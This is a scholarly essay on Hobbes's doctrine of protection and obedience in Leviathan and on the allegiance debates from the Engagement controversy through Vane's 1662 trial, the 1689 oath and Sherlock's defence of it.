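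For most people, then, taking the Engagement repeated a promise they had already made tacitly by living at home. It could still be useful as a clearer sign of that promise. It also gave people a chance to refuse, and a man could hardly promise tacitly while openly refusing. Hobbes would have to treat him as an enemy, to whom the republic owed no protection. The Engagement Act was less severe, since it closed the civil courts to him but left him the protection of the criminal law.

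### Whether refusal helps the enemy

Royalists who came to terms with Parliament had to answer the charge that they were helping the enemy. Parliament had seized many royalists' estates and let the owners recover them by paying a fine, called a composition. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, Hobbes argues that those who submit help the enemy with only part of their estates, while those who refuse help him with the whole, so submission and composition are really "a Detriment to the Enemy".

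Suppose a landowner collects £200 a year in rent and the occupying government taxes it at 15 per cent. If he submits, the government gets £30 a year. If he refuses and it confiscates his land, it gets £200. His refusal gives the enemy an extra £170 a year and leaves him with nothing to live on or send to the king.

The result changes if confiscation is expensive. If tenants leave or hold back their rent, the land may bring in only £60, and the government may have to spend £40 on a steward and guards. It then keeps £20, which is £10 less than the tax would have raised. Refusal helps the enemy only if the estate, after those costs, yields more than the tax. That is likely for one landowner with obedient tenants, but much less likely if every landowner in the county refuses together. Ascham had the same difficulty with taxes.

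The argument also applies only to people who have something to confiscate. A labourer who refuses to submit has no land for the enemy to seize, and the enemy loses his work. Even a landowner who submits gives the enemy more than money, since he promises to obey and to stop helping the other side. The enemy asks for that promise because it wants more than money, and a government might gladly give up £170 a year to be rid of a conspirator. Hobbes has shown only that submission need not be financially disloyal.

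### What a conqueror should not demand

A conqueror's right comes from people's submission, so he does not need them to think that he deserved to win. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, Hobbes says that a state is likely to die if its conquerors demand "an Approbation of all their actions past" as well as future obedience. His reason is that hardly any state began in a way that "can in conscience be justified".

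Hobbes's example is William the Conqueror. If the right of English kings depended on the justice of William's cause and their direct descent from him, a historian who found a flaw in either could release the whole country from obedience. Rous had also used the bad beginnings of English kings to defend the republic, but Hobbes warns its rulers that they weaken their position when they base it on the justice of the cause that brought them to power.

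Parliament had made this mistake in its Declaration of March 1649, which tried to prove that the Commons had been right to abolish the monarchy. It made the same mistake in the Engagement it required of its own councillors. Anyone told to obey because the king deserved to die has to consider whether the king did deserve it, and many people thought he did not. Hobbes's advice would have satisfied the ministers who were willing to live quietly under the republic but would not sign anything that seemed to approve of it.

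Hobbes adds that rulers who justify the war that brought them to power also justify every later rebellion that succeeds. The point is sound, but his own theory is open to the objection Sanderson had raised against Ascham, that it encourages ambitious men to try to seize power.

In chapter 15, Hobbes discusses the ambitious man through a character he calls the fool, who thinks it can be reasonable to break faith to gain a kingdom. Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and that anyone who does succeed has taught others to do the same to him. The second point applies even to a strong general. The first depends on his chances of success, so it would have been good advice to most conspirators in the 1650s, but not to Cromwell, who commanded the only large army in England.

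### Defending one's protector

In *A Review, and Conclusion*, Hobbes added a law of nature to those in chapter 15. This law requires everyone to protect in war, as far as he is able, the authority that protects him in peace. Hobbes thought it followed from his earlier laws, but wrote that "the Times require to have it inculcated".

Scholars disagree about which times Hobbes meant. Noel Malcolm, who edited *Leviathan* for Oxford University Press, reads the law as a call to defend the republic against the army that Charles II was raising in Scotland. Brito Vieira reads it as a condemnation of the people who had rebelled against Charles I. The words fit both readings, because Charles I had protected his subjects before 1642 and the Rump was protecting the same people in 1651. A reader in 1651 would have found the application to the Rump more urgent, because he could still act on it.

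The new law requires a man to defend his protector in war, but it can be reconciled with the freedom to submit because the duty comes first and ends when the enemy's garrisons reach his town. Consider a royalist on Charles II's route to Worcester who has lived openly under the Rump for two years. While the Rump's forces protect him, he must help them as far as he can, even if he would prefer the king to win. When Charles's army controls his district and his food supply, he may submit to Charles. After the battle he may submit to the Rump again. Hobbes at least tells this man what to look for when judging whether he is still in the republic's power, whereas Sanderson would have left the judgment to him.

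The order solves the logical problem better than the military one. A government most needs its subjects' help when it is beginning to lose, but that is also when they can see that they may soon be released from their duty to obey. If everyone in a town expects the others to submit as soon as the walls fall, few will take risks to defend them. Hobbes partly addresses this in chapter 21, where he says that everyone must fight when the country's defence needs all who can bear arms, because otherwise they set up the government in vain. But a man may submit to save his life once the enemy holds the town, so the duty to fight is hard to enforce on the people it most concerns.

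Hobbes's stated reason for the law is also too weak to support it. He says that a man who claims a right to preserve his own body contradicts himself if he also claims a right to destroy the person whose strength preserves it. At most this forbids him to attack his protector, and Hobbes needs a further argument to show that he must help defend that protector. The better argument is that it is unfair for people who want the government to defend them to leave all the danger to others. Hobbes comes close to this in chapter 30, where he says that taxes are the wages of those who hold the public sword, and that people must either fight for their own security or pay someone else to do it.

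The law also fits awkwardly with the principle that obligations come from a person's own acts, because it seems to bind anyone an authority protects, whether or not he has promised anything. Hobbes could reply that anyone who lives openly under an authority's protection has tacitly promised to obey it, but this reply depends on whether a tacit promise is really a promise.

### Whether the conquered have consented

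Living openly at home is weak evidence that someone has agreed to obey. In chapter 14 Hobbes defines a tacit sign of contract as anything that "sufficiently argues the will of the contractor". The widow's behaviour shows that she wants to keep her inn, but she might have kept it in the same way if she thought the new rulers were criminals whose power would not last. A person who sues a debtor in the republic's courts has done more to accept its authority than someone who merely stays where she was, since he asks it to use its power for him.

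Hobbes leaves someone living under a conqueror few ways to refuse consent. She can leave the country, hide and risk death as a spy, or refuse openly and become an enemy. He would still count obedience as her choice, because he thinks fear and liberty are compatible. But her consent is very weak evidence of her will if almost everything she can safely do counts as consent.

The difficulty is clearest in the case of infants. Hobbes bases a parent's authority on the child's consent, yet he says that nobody can make a covenant with animals because they do not understand speech, and newborns do not understand it either. He treats a promise that the child would have good reason to make as if the child had made it. If that is enough to create a duty, the duty comes mainly from the parent's power to save or destroy the child, and the promise adds little.

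Baumgold (2013) raises a related problem in *"Trust" in Hobbes's Political Thought*. The victor seems to decide whether the relationship rests on consent, because he decides who goes free and who stays in chains. Two captives may both be willing to promise obedience, but only the one whom the victor trusts comes to owe it.

She thinks trust solves the problem. Roman lawyers had justified slavery by saying that generals saved their prisoners' lives by selling them instead of killing them. Hobbes kept the idea that master and captive exchange benefits, but limited the duty to captives whom the master trusts with their liberty. On this reading, the master takes a risk by leaving the captive free to run away or attack him, and the captive serves him in return. Subjects and sovereigns stand in the same relationship, and subjects may change their allegiance if the government fails to do its part.

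This explains well why chains matter so much to Hobbes. It is less convincing for a whole country, because a conqueror leaves most people at liberty whether he trusts them or not. The Rump could not have imprisoned every royalist in England. If it left them free because it had no room in its gaols, it was not trusting them as a captor trusts a man when he unties him and takes his word.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Hobbes held that a government is legitimate if it can effectively protect those who have consented to obey it, however it came to power. Hobbes wanted legitimacy to rest on both protection and consent. His theory accounts well for someone who accepts terms and then lives by them, such as a paroled prisoner or a landowner who has compounded for his estate. For the innkeeper, he relies on consent that she may never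 have given. His readers have long disagreed about whether that makes him a de facto theorist.

### Who decides that protection has failed

Hobbes thought that private judgment about government was a main cause of civil war. In chapter 18 he makes the sovereign the judge of what peace and defence require, and of which opinions people may teach. But if a subject's duty ends when protection does, someone has to decide when protection has ended, and the sovereign is unlikely to declare that it has. Hobbes says that a man's obedience follows protection "wheresoever a man seeth it", which suggests that each person judges for himself. Howard Warrender drew that conclusion, according to Sheridan's *Resisting the Scaffold*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if each subject judges whether the protection is good enough, people may never really have left the state of nature.

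This is less serious than it sounds, because the test of guards and garrisons only requires a subject to notice whose soldiers are at the town gate and who can stop the grain carts, not to assess the quality of the government. His neighbours will mostly see the same thing. Chapter 29 gives an even more public test, by which the commonwealth dissolves, and everyone is free, when the enemy has won a final victory and the commonwealth's forces no longer keep the field. Ascham and Rous had also preferred questions about possession because ordinary people could answer them.

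Hobbes also limits what a subject may do with his judgment. Brito Vieira distinguishes the right to resist an immediate physical threat, which Hobbes thinks nobody can give up, from a right to rebel together, which Hobbes denies. A condemned man may resist his executioner, but he may not use his own execution as grounds for telling others that the government has fallen.

Neither test is much use when protection fails slowly. A government might hold every garrison in the country but no longer be able to keep bandits off the northern roads. A carrier robbed three times in a year has some reason to think himself unprotected, while a shopkeeper in the capital has none. If the carrier stops paying taxes and hires his own guards, the government has less money to clear the roads, and other people begin to doubt it too. Their doubts can bring down a government that would otherwise have survived.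 Hobbes's tests suit conquest, where one protector usually fails as another arrives.

### How much protection subjects are owed

For Hobbes, whether subjects owe a government obedience depends on what protection includes. On a narrow reading, protection means only keeping people alive, so they would still owe obedience to a government that kept out invaders and hanged murderers but left them cold, hungry and in constant fear of its officials. *Leviathan No More* (Hallenbrook, 2016) argues for a broader reading, in which natural right limits rulers by requiring them to protect people's ability to live commodiously, meaning in reasonable comfort, as well as their lives. On this reading, rulers who overstep that limit cease to be sovereign, and their former subjects may seek protection as each thinks fit.

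Several passages support the broader reading. Hobbes says in chapter 17 that people set up governments for "a more contented life" as well as for their preservation. In chapter 30 he makes the sovereign responsible for the people's safety, by which he means not only "a bare preservation" but also the other comforts that people can get by lawful work. He also asks there for equal justice for rich and poor, and public support for people who cannot work. The most important passage is in chapter 14, where he says that people give up rights to secure their lives and the means of preserving life so "as not to be weary of it". He uses this purpose to decide which rights nobody can give up, so it affects the subject's duty as well as the ruler's.

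Other passages strongly suggest that a ruler keeps his authority even if he governs badly. In chapter 30, Hobbes says that the sovereign answers only to God for the people's safety. In chapter 21, he says that a sovereign who kills an innocent subject sins against God but does the subject no injury, because the subject had authorised everything the sovereign might do. Hobbes also says that the subject's obligation ends when the sovereign loses the power by which he is *able* to protect, and a cruel government with a good army still has that power.

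Chapter 21 suggests a position between the two. If the sovereign orders a man to go without food, medicine or anything else he needs to live, the man may disobey, but Hobbes does not say that he then stops being a subject. If tax collectors come for the last of a family's grain, for example, the family may hide it, though the sovereign may punish them, and they must still obey the laws against theft and murder. This reading gives people some protection against a harsh ruler without dissolving the commonwealth each time he is harsh. It fits the text better than Hallenbrook's, though it requires taking the phrase about being weary of life as a guide to which commands people may refuse.

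The broader reading also makes it harder to decide when protection has failed, because people disagree more about how much hardship makes a life intolerable than about whose troops hold the town. *The Grand Case of Conscience Stated* had complained about soldiers living in other people's houses. By Hobbes's test of guards and garrisons, those soldiers were a sign that the Rump was in control. On Hallenbrook's reading, a householder could ask whether living with them was bad enough to release him from obedience, and his neighbours might answer differently.

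## How Hobbes was read, from 1651 to modern scholarship

Hobbes's first readers disagreed about whose side he was on. In May 1651 his friend Robert Payne passed on a report from Oxford that Hobbes "seems to favour the present Government". That summer William Rand, an English republican in Amsterdam, thought parts of *Leviathan* were the work of a man "passionately addicted to the royall interest", though he also expected Hobbes to come over to Parliament's side. Brian Duppa, a royalist bishop, found "strange mixtures" in the book. Parkin (2007), in *Leviathan (1651–1654)*, quotes all three letters and suggests that Hobbes may have meant the book to be hard to label, since he cared more about peace than about either party and a party label could be dangerous.

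### The royalist attack

The royalists who attacked the book in print were surer of themselves. Sir Robert Filmer, who thought kings held the authority of fathers, replied to it in 1652. He approved of the unlimited power Hobbes gave sovereigns but objected to founding it on an agreement among individuals who kept the right to save themselves. As Brito Vieira recounts, Filmer concluded that such a theory was "destructive to all Government whatsoever, and even to the Leviathan it selfe".

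John Bramhall, the exiled Bishop of Derry, had already quarrelled with Hobbes about free will when he called *Leviathan* a "Rebel's Catechism" in 1658. His evidence was a passage in chapter 21, where Hobbes says that men who have rebelled, or committed some other capital crime, and who all expect to die for it, may join together and defend one another. Taking up arms was unjust, but fighting on is "no new unjust act", and it is not unjust at all if they do it only to save their lives. An offer of pardon removes the excuse. In *Castigations of Mr. Hobbes his last animadversions*, Bramhall also accused Hobbes of contradicting himself constantly and of holding opinions that "destroy all humane society".

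Edward Hyde, Earl of Clarendon, who had advised both Charles I and Charles II, finished his own attack, *A Survey of Mr Hobbes His Leviathan*, in exile in 1670. He doubts that the limit about pardons would ever operate, because a band strong enough to hold off the law is unlikely to lay down its arms in return for nothing but its members' lives. He objects just as strongly to the rule that obedience lasts only as long as protection, because it lets subjects leave their king "when he hath most need of their assistance". Under that rule, if an invader seized one town and the king could not drive him out at once, the townspeople could lawfully become the invader's subjects.

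Clarendon thought the sovereign's unlimited power made this more likely, because people who believe the king may take everything they own have little to lose from a change of king. He wrote that Hobbes had raised the sovereign to a great height and left him on a precipice from which the smallest invasion or rebellion could throw him.

Clarendon's complaint helps to explain how royalists could accuse *Leviathan* of both serving the victors and licensing rebels. They believed that a subject's duty to the king did not depend on who was winning. In their view, a writer who said it did helped rebels before the battle, by showing them what they stood to gain and showing the king's supporters when they could give up, and helped them again afterwards, by telling everyone to obey them. Hobbes did condemn rebellion as a breach of covenant. But he held that rebels had a right to rule once they had won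 and people had submitted to them, and in 1651 he did not say what, if anything, they still had to answer for.

Clarendon added a charge of personal betrayal. In the spring of 1651 Hobbes visited him in Paris and described some of the book's conclusions. Clarendon asked why he would publish such doctrine, and after some half-joking talk Hobbes answered, "The truth is, I have a mind to go home." Clarendon decided that Hobbes had designed the book to defend Cromwell's usurpation. This fits the dates poorly, since the Rump was governing England in 1651 and Cromwell did not become Lord Protector until December 1653. Clarendon also blamed Hobbes for advising conquerors to demand approval of their past actions, although Hobbes had warned them against this.

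Clarendon's own earlier reactions also count against him. Parkin notes that Clarendon and Bramhall had disliked *De Cive*, the Latin book Hobbes published in 1642, because it gave royalists an excuse to make terms with Parliament. Hobbes had therefore not invented the doctrine to get home, though he may well have published *Leviathan* partly for that reason. At the end of 1651 Clarendon used his influence to have Hobbes barred from the exiled court, and Hobbes went back to England and submitted. By his own rule he was free to submit, because the king had withdrawn his protection.

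### The Latin edition of 1668

Charles II forgave Hobbes after 1660, but several of Hobbes's enemies had become bishops or ministers. In November 1661 Seth Ward, soon to be Bishop of Exeter, preached against writers who made right and wrong depend on "the pleasure of the prevailing Force". In October 1666, a month after the Great Fire of London, the House of Commons told a committee to investigate books that tended to atheism, naming *Leviathan*. One member heard of a proposal to burn it. Parkin argues in *Baiting the Bear* that such episodes gave Hobbes, who turned eighty in 1668, good reason to be afraid.

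In that year's Latin translation of *Leviathan*, Hobbes left out *A Review, and Conclusion*, the chapter that told people when they could submit to a conqueror. He replaced it with three dialogues on the Nicene Creed, heresy and the objections to his theology. He also rewrote the passage on rebels to argue, as Brito Vieira describes it, that they were wrong to begin and go on doing wrong as long as they fight. In chapter 27 he stressed that overthrowing a monarch is a crime, and that the rebels can still be punished for it under the next regime.

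The change to chapter 27 fits the argument of 1651 better than one might expect. A Yorkshire magistrate in 1655 could owe Cromwell obedience because he had accepted Cromwell's protection, while the men who had executed Charles I were still guilty of breaking their covenant with the king's other subjects. Charles II could therefore punish the regicides on his return without implying that the magistrate had been wrong to obey.

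The new version of the rebels passage is harder to reconcile with Hobbes's views, which he still held, that nobody can give up the right to resist being killed and that injustice is the breaking of a covenant. A rebel who never promised to let himself be hanged does not seem to break a promise by resisting the hangman. Hobbes could answer that the rebel breaks his promise of obedience every day he stays in arms. That answer is reasonable if the rebel could slip away and live quietly, but less so if the king's troops have him surrounded and mean to execute him. Filmer objected to the right of self-defence itself, and Hobbes could not meet that objection by rewording one passage.

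The philosopher Susanne Sreedhar has revived it. She argues that if self-preservation justifies continuing a rebellion, it should also justify starting one. A. P. Martinich answers that a driver might as well claim a right to run a red light because, once he was in the junction, he had a right to keep going. Brito Vieira agrees. The comparison works for people who were safe until they rebelled, but it works less well for people whom the sovereign already intended to kill, since they were in danger before they had done anything wrong. Hobbes lets each of them resist, but he denies that subjects can act together as a people against their sovereign.

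Brito Vieira concludes that the cuts of 1668 did not change Hobbes's political theory, because the rule about protection and obedience was already in the body of the book. Clarendon unintentionally provides good evidence for this in his list of Hobbes's most dangerous maxims, all taken from the first two parts of *Leviathan*. The list includes the freedom to submit once the enemy's guards control a man's livelihood, and a duty to defend one's new protector. That duty comes from chapter 29, and the Review repeats it as a law of nature. The most important rule lost with the Review was that a soldier may not submit while his army keeps the field and maintains him. In 1651 that rule had helped Charles II as much as the republic.

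### Whether Hobbes was a de facto theorist

Modern scholars have argued about whether Hobbes belongs with Ascham, Nedham and the other engagers. Skinner counts him among them, as the ablest of the writers who gave the republic the justification it needed. The Review's reference to recent books on conquest supports this reading, as does Nedham's use of Hobbes's work in 1650. Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes’s Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, follows Skinner and thinks most Hobbes scholars now do, with the remaining controversy mainly about periods when one ruler is replacing another.

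Burgess objects to Skinner's grouping of Hobbes with the engagers. Skinner's first essay, in 1966, stressed Hobbes's parallels with Ascham. His later work accepted that Hobbes was more systematic and more secular than the rest, but Burgess thinks it still made the engagers too secular. Many of them argued that God had given the republic its power, and pamphleteers were still saying the same of Cromwell in 1655. Burgess says that God's relation to government is much more complex in Hobbes than in the writers who relied on providence, and he does not treat Hobbes as simply secular either.

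This is a good reason not to treat the engagers as a school of minor Hobbesians. It is weaker evidence that Hobbes was not a de facto theorist, since people can reach the same conclusion from different premises. Hobbes's arguments most resemble Ascham's arguments from need and possession, which do not depend on providence.

Kinch Hoekstra, in a 2004 essay, and Brito Vieira, who largely agrees with him, argue that consent distinguishes Hobbes from Ascham and Nedham. On their reading, Hobbes thought that a ruler who effectively protects people has a right to their obedience only because they have consented, and he inferred their consent from their acceptance of protection. Ascham thought possession was enough to create a duty to obey, and Nedham thought force was enough to create a title to rule. On the consent reading, Hobbes had little use for the distinction between de facto and de jure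 authority, because a power that protects people who have accepted its protection rules them by right.

Parkin adds a reason for Hobbes to make this clear. By the time Hobbes finished the book, the government's newsbook, *Mercurius Politicus*, had printed extracts from his earlier work, and this had associated him with the view that might makes right. Charles II had also gone to Scotland to raise an army, so the king's cause was no longer obviously lost. In Parkin's view, Hobbes wrote the Review to tell the engagers that conquest without consent gives no right, and to tell royalist soldiers that they could not yet desert. On this reading, Hobbes wrote the chapter that royalists hated most partly to distance himself from the republic's propagandists.

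Noel Malcolm reads the Review as a pledge of obedience to the Commonwealth, though he suggests that Hobbes wrote the chapters on conquest with the exiled court's policy debates in mind. Brito Vieira objects that Hobbes gave Charles II a fine manuscript copy of the book, which would have been an unreasonable gift if it ended by endorsing the king's enemies. But Charles left for Scotland in June 1650 and returned to Paris only after his defeat at Worcester, so Hobbes probably presented the manuscript when the royalist cause was already lost. By then the Review could no longer draw soldiers away from a royal army, but it could explain to the king why his followers in England were making their peace with the republic.

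Malcolm's reading is also compatible with Hoekstra's, because Malcolm describes what Hobbes was doing when he published the chapter, while Hoekstra describes what Hobbes thought made obedience a duty. If consent creates the duty, a pledge of obedience is what Hobbes would expect from someone about to come home.

### What the earlier books show

Some historians have thought that Hobbes changed his mind about political obligation when the king lost. *Leviathan* alone cannot settle this, because he seems to have begun it late in 1649 and so wrote all of it during the Engagement controversy. His earlier accounts are better evidence.

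| Text | Date | When the old duty ends | What creates the new duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Elements of Law* | 1640 | An enemy overthrows the commonwealth, or the sovereign banishes the subject for good | The defeated man yields himself captive |
| *De Cive* | 1642 | Enemies hold the commonwealth and resistance is impossible | The captive promises to serve the man who spares him |
| *Leviathan*, chapter 21 | 1651 | The sovereign can no longer protect the subject | The subject accepts life and liberty on condition of obeying the victor |
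| *A Review, and Conclusion* | 1651 | The same, but a soldier must wait until his army stops keeping the field or maintaining him | The subject submits in words or by another clear sign, such as living openly under the victor's protection |

Both early books predate the king's defeat and already make the duty to a conqueror depend on something the conquered person does. Hobbes dedicated *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* to the Earl of Newcastle, then governor to the future Charles II. *De Corpore Politico*, from which Nedham took his extracts in 1650, was the second half of this work. Nedham was therefore defending the republic with an argument Hobbes had written for the prince's governor ten years earlier.

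Two details did change. In *De Cive* a sovereign whose country has fallen to the enemy has already lost his authority, while in *Leviathan* a defeated monarch keeps his right and only his subjects' duty ends. On this point *Leviathan*, which royalists called a betrayal, was more favourable to an exiled king than *De Cive* had been in 1642. The other change helped the republic and brought Hobbes closest to the engagers. A man who yields himself captive to a soldier knows what he is doing, but the Review treats the conduct of almost anyone who stays at home as a promise.

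### Where the readings come apart

If everyone who lives under a ruler's protection has consented, it may not seem to matter whether the duty to obey comes from the consent or from the ruler's power. An innkeeper who has lived quietly under the Rump for two years must obey it on either view.

Suppose, however, that the republic's troops take a town one night. The next day, before anyone has submitted, a carter smuggles a barrel of gunpowder out to the king's army. The troops already control his food supply and are keeping looters out of his street. According to Saunders, the minister who preached that full possession makes a power lawful, the carter has resisted a lawful power. On the consent reading of Hobbes, he has done the new rulers no injustice, because he was free to submit but had not, and soldiers can overcome a man without conquering him. They may shoot him as an enemy but not try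 him as a traitor, a distinction Coke had also drawn for invaders. If the carter is still trading openly in the town a month later, Hobbes would say he has promised to obey, and the two views agree again.

This is a period of transition, and Kiesselbach thinks the controversy has mostly narrowed to such periods. They are short, but they are when people in a civil war most need to know what they owe and to whom.

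The disagreement is harder to resolve in the case of a landlord who announces at the market cross every year that he does not accept the republic, but lives peaceably on his land. If possession creates the duty, his announcements make no difference, but if consent creates it, he seems to owe nothing, since he has openly refused consent. He is no safer on the consent reading, because Hobbes says in chapter 28 that harm done to a declared enemy is not punishment. The landlord therefore could not complain, as a disobedient subject could, that the republic had exceeded the penalty set by law.

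Hobbes might reply that the landlord promises to obey by staying on his land, whatever he says at the market cross. But if only leaving the country or hiding counts as refusal, "consent" just means being in the ruler's power, and Skinner's description of Hobbes is right in substance. Hobbes's treatment of infants, who are supposed to have promised before they can speak, supports that reading. His prisoner in chains is evidence against it, because the captor may feed and guard him for years without acquiring any right to his obedience. For adults the prisoner is the better guide, which favours Hoekstra and Brito Vieira. It also means that the republic could not make the landlord a subject just by protecting him.

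## Allegiance from the Restoration to Hume, 1660 to 1748

After Charles II returned to England in May 1660, his courts could consider whether people who had served the republic had committed treason against him while he was abroad. Parliament's Act of Indemnity pardoned almost everyone for what they had done in the war and under the governments that followed. It excluded most of the surviving men who had tried Charles I, along with a few others, including Sir Henry Vane. At his trial in June 1662, Vane argued that nobody can commit treason against a king who is out of possession.

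### Sir Henry Vane's defence

Vane had sat for Hull in the Parliament that fought Charles I and had helped run the republic's navy, but he took no part in the king's trial. According to *The Tryal of Sir Henry Vane Kt* (1662), which sympathisers published after his death, he told the court that he had stayed away from the Commons from early December 1648 until a week after the execution, and had refused an oath approving of it.

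The attorney general limited the charges to the reign of Charles II, but he counted that reign from 30 January 1649. His first evidence was a warrant of that date, apparently in Vane's hand, ordering stores for the ships that guarded the English coast. Vane called it a forgery. The attorney general then showed that Vane had signed orders for muskets and drums and had sat on the Council of State, whose first instruction was to suppress anyone claiming the throne through the late king.

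Vane answered with a passage from Coke, who had written that "king" in the medieval statute of treasons means a king in possession of the crown, even if someone else has the right to it. Charles had been out of possession for eleven years, and even his best friends had brought cases in courts that sat in another name. Vane added that he had acted by the authority of Parliament, which under an act of 1641 could not be dissolved without its own consent.

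The solicitor general replied that under Vane's rule nobody could punish a rebellion that succeeded. One of the judges, Twisden, found a way to convict without contradicting Coke. He held that Charles had become "King de facto" at the instant his father died. This is hard to take literally, since Charles did not govern England in 1650. Twisden was treating possession as something the law gives to an heir. On that view rebels can never take it from him, and there is no difference between a king in fact and a king by right. Another judge, Windham, answered the appeal to Parliament by saying that a Parliament ends with the king who called it, as a marriage ends when a spouse dies, and that nothing a House does while soldiers keep members out has legal force.

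The jury convicted Vane in about half an hour. For the day of his sentence he prepared a fuller argument from the statute of 1495, which protected people who served the king in possession, but the court cut him short. He expected the objection that England had had no king in the 1650s. The people who made war and peace, coined money and held the power of life and death were "the Powers regnant", he wrote, whatever they called themselves, and the reason for the law applied equally to them. Subjects needed to be able to "safely pay their Allegiance when they receive Protection". Otherwise the king in fact would hang one man for loyalty to the king by right, and the king by right, on his return, would hang the man's neighbour for disloyalty.

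Vane's argument would have served a customs clerk, who had no say in who governed England, better than it served Vane, who had been one of the few dozen men governing it. Ascham had excused the people whom a usurper conquers but not the usurper. Vane tried to place himself among those excused by saying that he had signed the Council's warrants at its command, so that his hand was "not so much active as passive". The excuse was weak because he had sometimes been the Council's president.

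The lawyer Edward East later defended the verdict by arguing that Vane had actively kept Charles out. *Allegiance and The Usurper* (1967) objects that this is irrelevant if people owe no allegiance to a king out of possession. The objection is sound as a point about treason, because treason is a breach of allegiance. The case settled little, since most later writers on English criminal law repeated Coke's rule, on which Vane had relied. One legal treatise, excerpted in the University of Chicago Press's *Article 3, Section 3, Clauses 1 and 2*, calls protection and allegiance "reciprocal Obligations" and concludes that subjects owe allegiance only to whoever actually exercises royal power. William Blackstone was more cautious. He thought that the law excused subjects who obeyed a king in fact, but did not command them to oppose the king by right.

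Both Houses had asked Charles to spare Vane's life if a court convicted him, and Charles had agreed. After the trial he wrote to Clarendon that Vane was "too dangerous a man to let live", if they could honestly put him out of the way. On 14 June Vane went to the scaffold, where trumpeters drowned out his speech.

### The oath of 1689

After 1660 the Church of England taught that kings hold their authority from God by inheritance. *Wherefore we must be subject, not because of wrath only*, a survey of political thought from 1660 to 1714, describes obedience to "the powers that be" as the basic rule of this teaching. The engagers had used the same biblical text to defend the republic, but preachers now used it to support the restored king and his heirs. Parliament required clergymen, town officials and militia officers to swear that it was "not lawfull upon any pretence whatsoever" to take up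 arms against the king, as *The Struggle for Sovereignty* recounts.

Many of these men were still alive in November 1688, when William of Orange, the Dutch ruler and nephew of James II, landed in Devon with an army. James fled to France the next month. In February 1689 an assembly called the Convention declared that he had abdicated and gave the crown to William and his wife Mary, James's daughter. Office holders and clergymen then had to swear to be faithful and bear true allegiance to the new king and queen. The old oath had called the monarch "lawful and rightful", but the new one omitted those words. Like the phrase "as it is now established" in the Engagement, the omission allowed people to promise obedience without saying who was entitled to it. About four hundred clergymen still refused and lost their posts, including William Sancroft, the Archbishop of Canterbury. People called them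 nonjurors, from the Latin for "to swear".

A London bookseller reissued Ascham's *A seasonable discourse* for this audience in 1689, without the author's name. The 72-page pamphlet kept the four old questions about taxes, service, oaths and final allegiance, but it had a new title that mentioned "especially" the case of "a king deserting his kingdoms". This suited William's supporters better than Ascham's own argument, which was that even a blameless king loses his subjects' allegiance when he loses possession. A king who deserts seems to have given up his subjects himself, so they need not feel that they abandoned him. But desertion was a poor description of what James had done, since he had fled from an invading army and landed in Ireland in March 1689 to fight for his crown.

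Some of William's other defenders said that he had conquered James in a just war. *Edmund Bohun and Jus Gentium in the Revolution Debate, 1689–1693* (Goldie, 1977) traces this argument to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius and shows that several bishops used it. On this view, the war was between two princes, so subjects could accept the winner without having rebelled. The House of Commons disliked the idea that it represented a conquered people. In January 1693 it ordered the public burning of a pamphlet that called William and Mary conquerors and of a pastoral letter by Gilbert Burnet, the Bishop of Salisbury. Bohun, the licenser who had approved the pamphlet, lost his job.

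The anonymous *Animadversions Upon the Modern Explanation of 11 Hen. 7. Cap. 1*, which Goldie attributes to the nonjuror Jeremy Collier and dates to 1689, had already remarked that people who swore to William as a conqueror were swearing that the old laws had lapsed, and that he could sell them to the West Indies without doing them any legal wrong.

Collier mainly attacked the lawyers who relied on possession and the statute of 1495. He pointed out that the statute was English and that James was still the de facto king in Ireland. A defender of William who relied on possession alone therefore had to tell a Protestant in Dublin to obey James in 1689 and William a year later, when William's army took the city. Ascham and Hobbes would have accepted this, but few of William's supporters wanted to say it.

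Collier was less successful with the statute itself. He noted that it denies its benefit to anyone who later abandons his allegiance. If the de facto king wins a civil war, his followers do not need the statute, because he is unlikely to punish them for fighting on his side. If the de jure king wins, they have to submit to him, which means abandoning the de facto king, so they lose the statute's benefit when they need it. Collier concluded that the law had been only a temporary measure for Henry VII. But his dilemma would have applied just as much in Henry's lifetime, so on this reading the statute never protected anybody. Parliament more likely meant the exception for people who changed sides during the war.

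His argument about the statute's purpose was stronger. In 1495 ordinary people could not tell whether York or Lancaster had the better claim, and it seemed harsh to punish them for guessing wrong. In 1689 everybody knew who James was, so nobody could plead that excuse. But Vane's reason for the statute, that a subject should not be in danger from two kings at once, applies in both cases.

### Sherlock and the "thoroughly settled" government

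William Sherlock, the Master of the Temple in London, at first refused the oath but took it in August 1690. He explained why in *The case of the allegiance due to soveraign powers*, which reached a sixth edition in 1691. He had found his answer in a book that Sancroft had published in January 1690 because Sancroft thought it supported the nonjurors. The book contained rules that an assembly of the English clergy had drawn up in 1606, under the direction of John Overall. According to one rule, when rebels or invaders set up a new government, its authority is God's, and people must obey it once the change is "thoroughly settled". James I had refused to approve the rules, complaining that if the king of Spain ever conquered England, he would, by this rule, hold God's authority over the English.

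Sherlock holds that all authority to govern comes from God. God no longer names kings through prophets, as he did in ancient Israel, so he must now give authority through events. Gee had objected to the engagers that God permits many things, including burglaries, without approving of them. Sherlock answers that this distinction between permission and approval does not apply to thrones, because a king's power affects a whole nation and God would not let a man have it without also giving him the authority to use it. So whoever is fully settled on the throne has God's authority, even if he got there wickedly.

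The dispossessed king keeps what Sherlock calls his legal right. His subjects did wrong if they helped to drive him out, and the law of the land may still name him as king. But a legal right is a claim against other people, not against God, who has given the authority to someone else. Subjects owe allegiance to whoever holds that authority, so they owe it to the new king. Hobbes had also separated a defeated monarch's right from his subjects' duty, but he based this on their need for protection, whereas Sherlock based it on God's transfer of authority. Sherlock also regarded power as evidence of where God had put the right to rule, and denied that power itself gives that right.

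John Kettlewell answered Sherlock in 1691 with *The duty of allegiance settled upon its true grounds*, and Thomas Wagstaffe followed in 1692 with *An ansvver to Dr. Sherlock's Vindication of The case of allegiance*. The nonjurors' basic objection was that events could not release people from oaths to James that God's commands and the law required them to keep. Gee had made the same basic objection forty years earlier. Sherlock's reply about the importance of thrones does not answer it, because a famine also affects a whole nation and nobody thinks that God therefore forbids people to end it.

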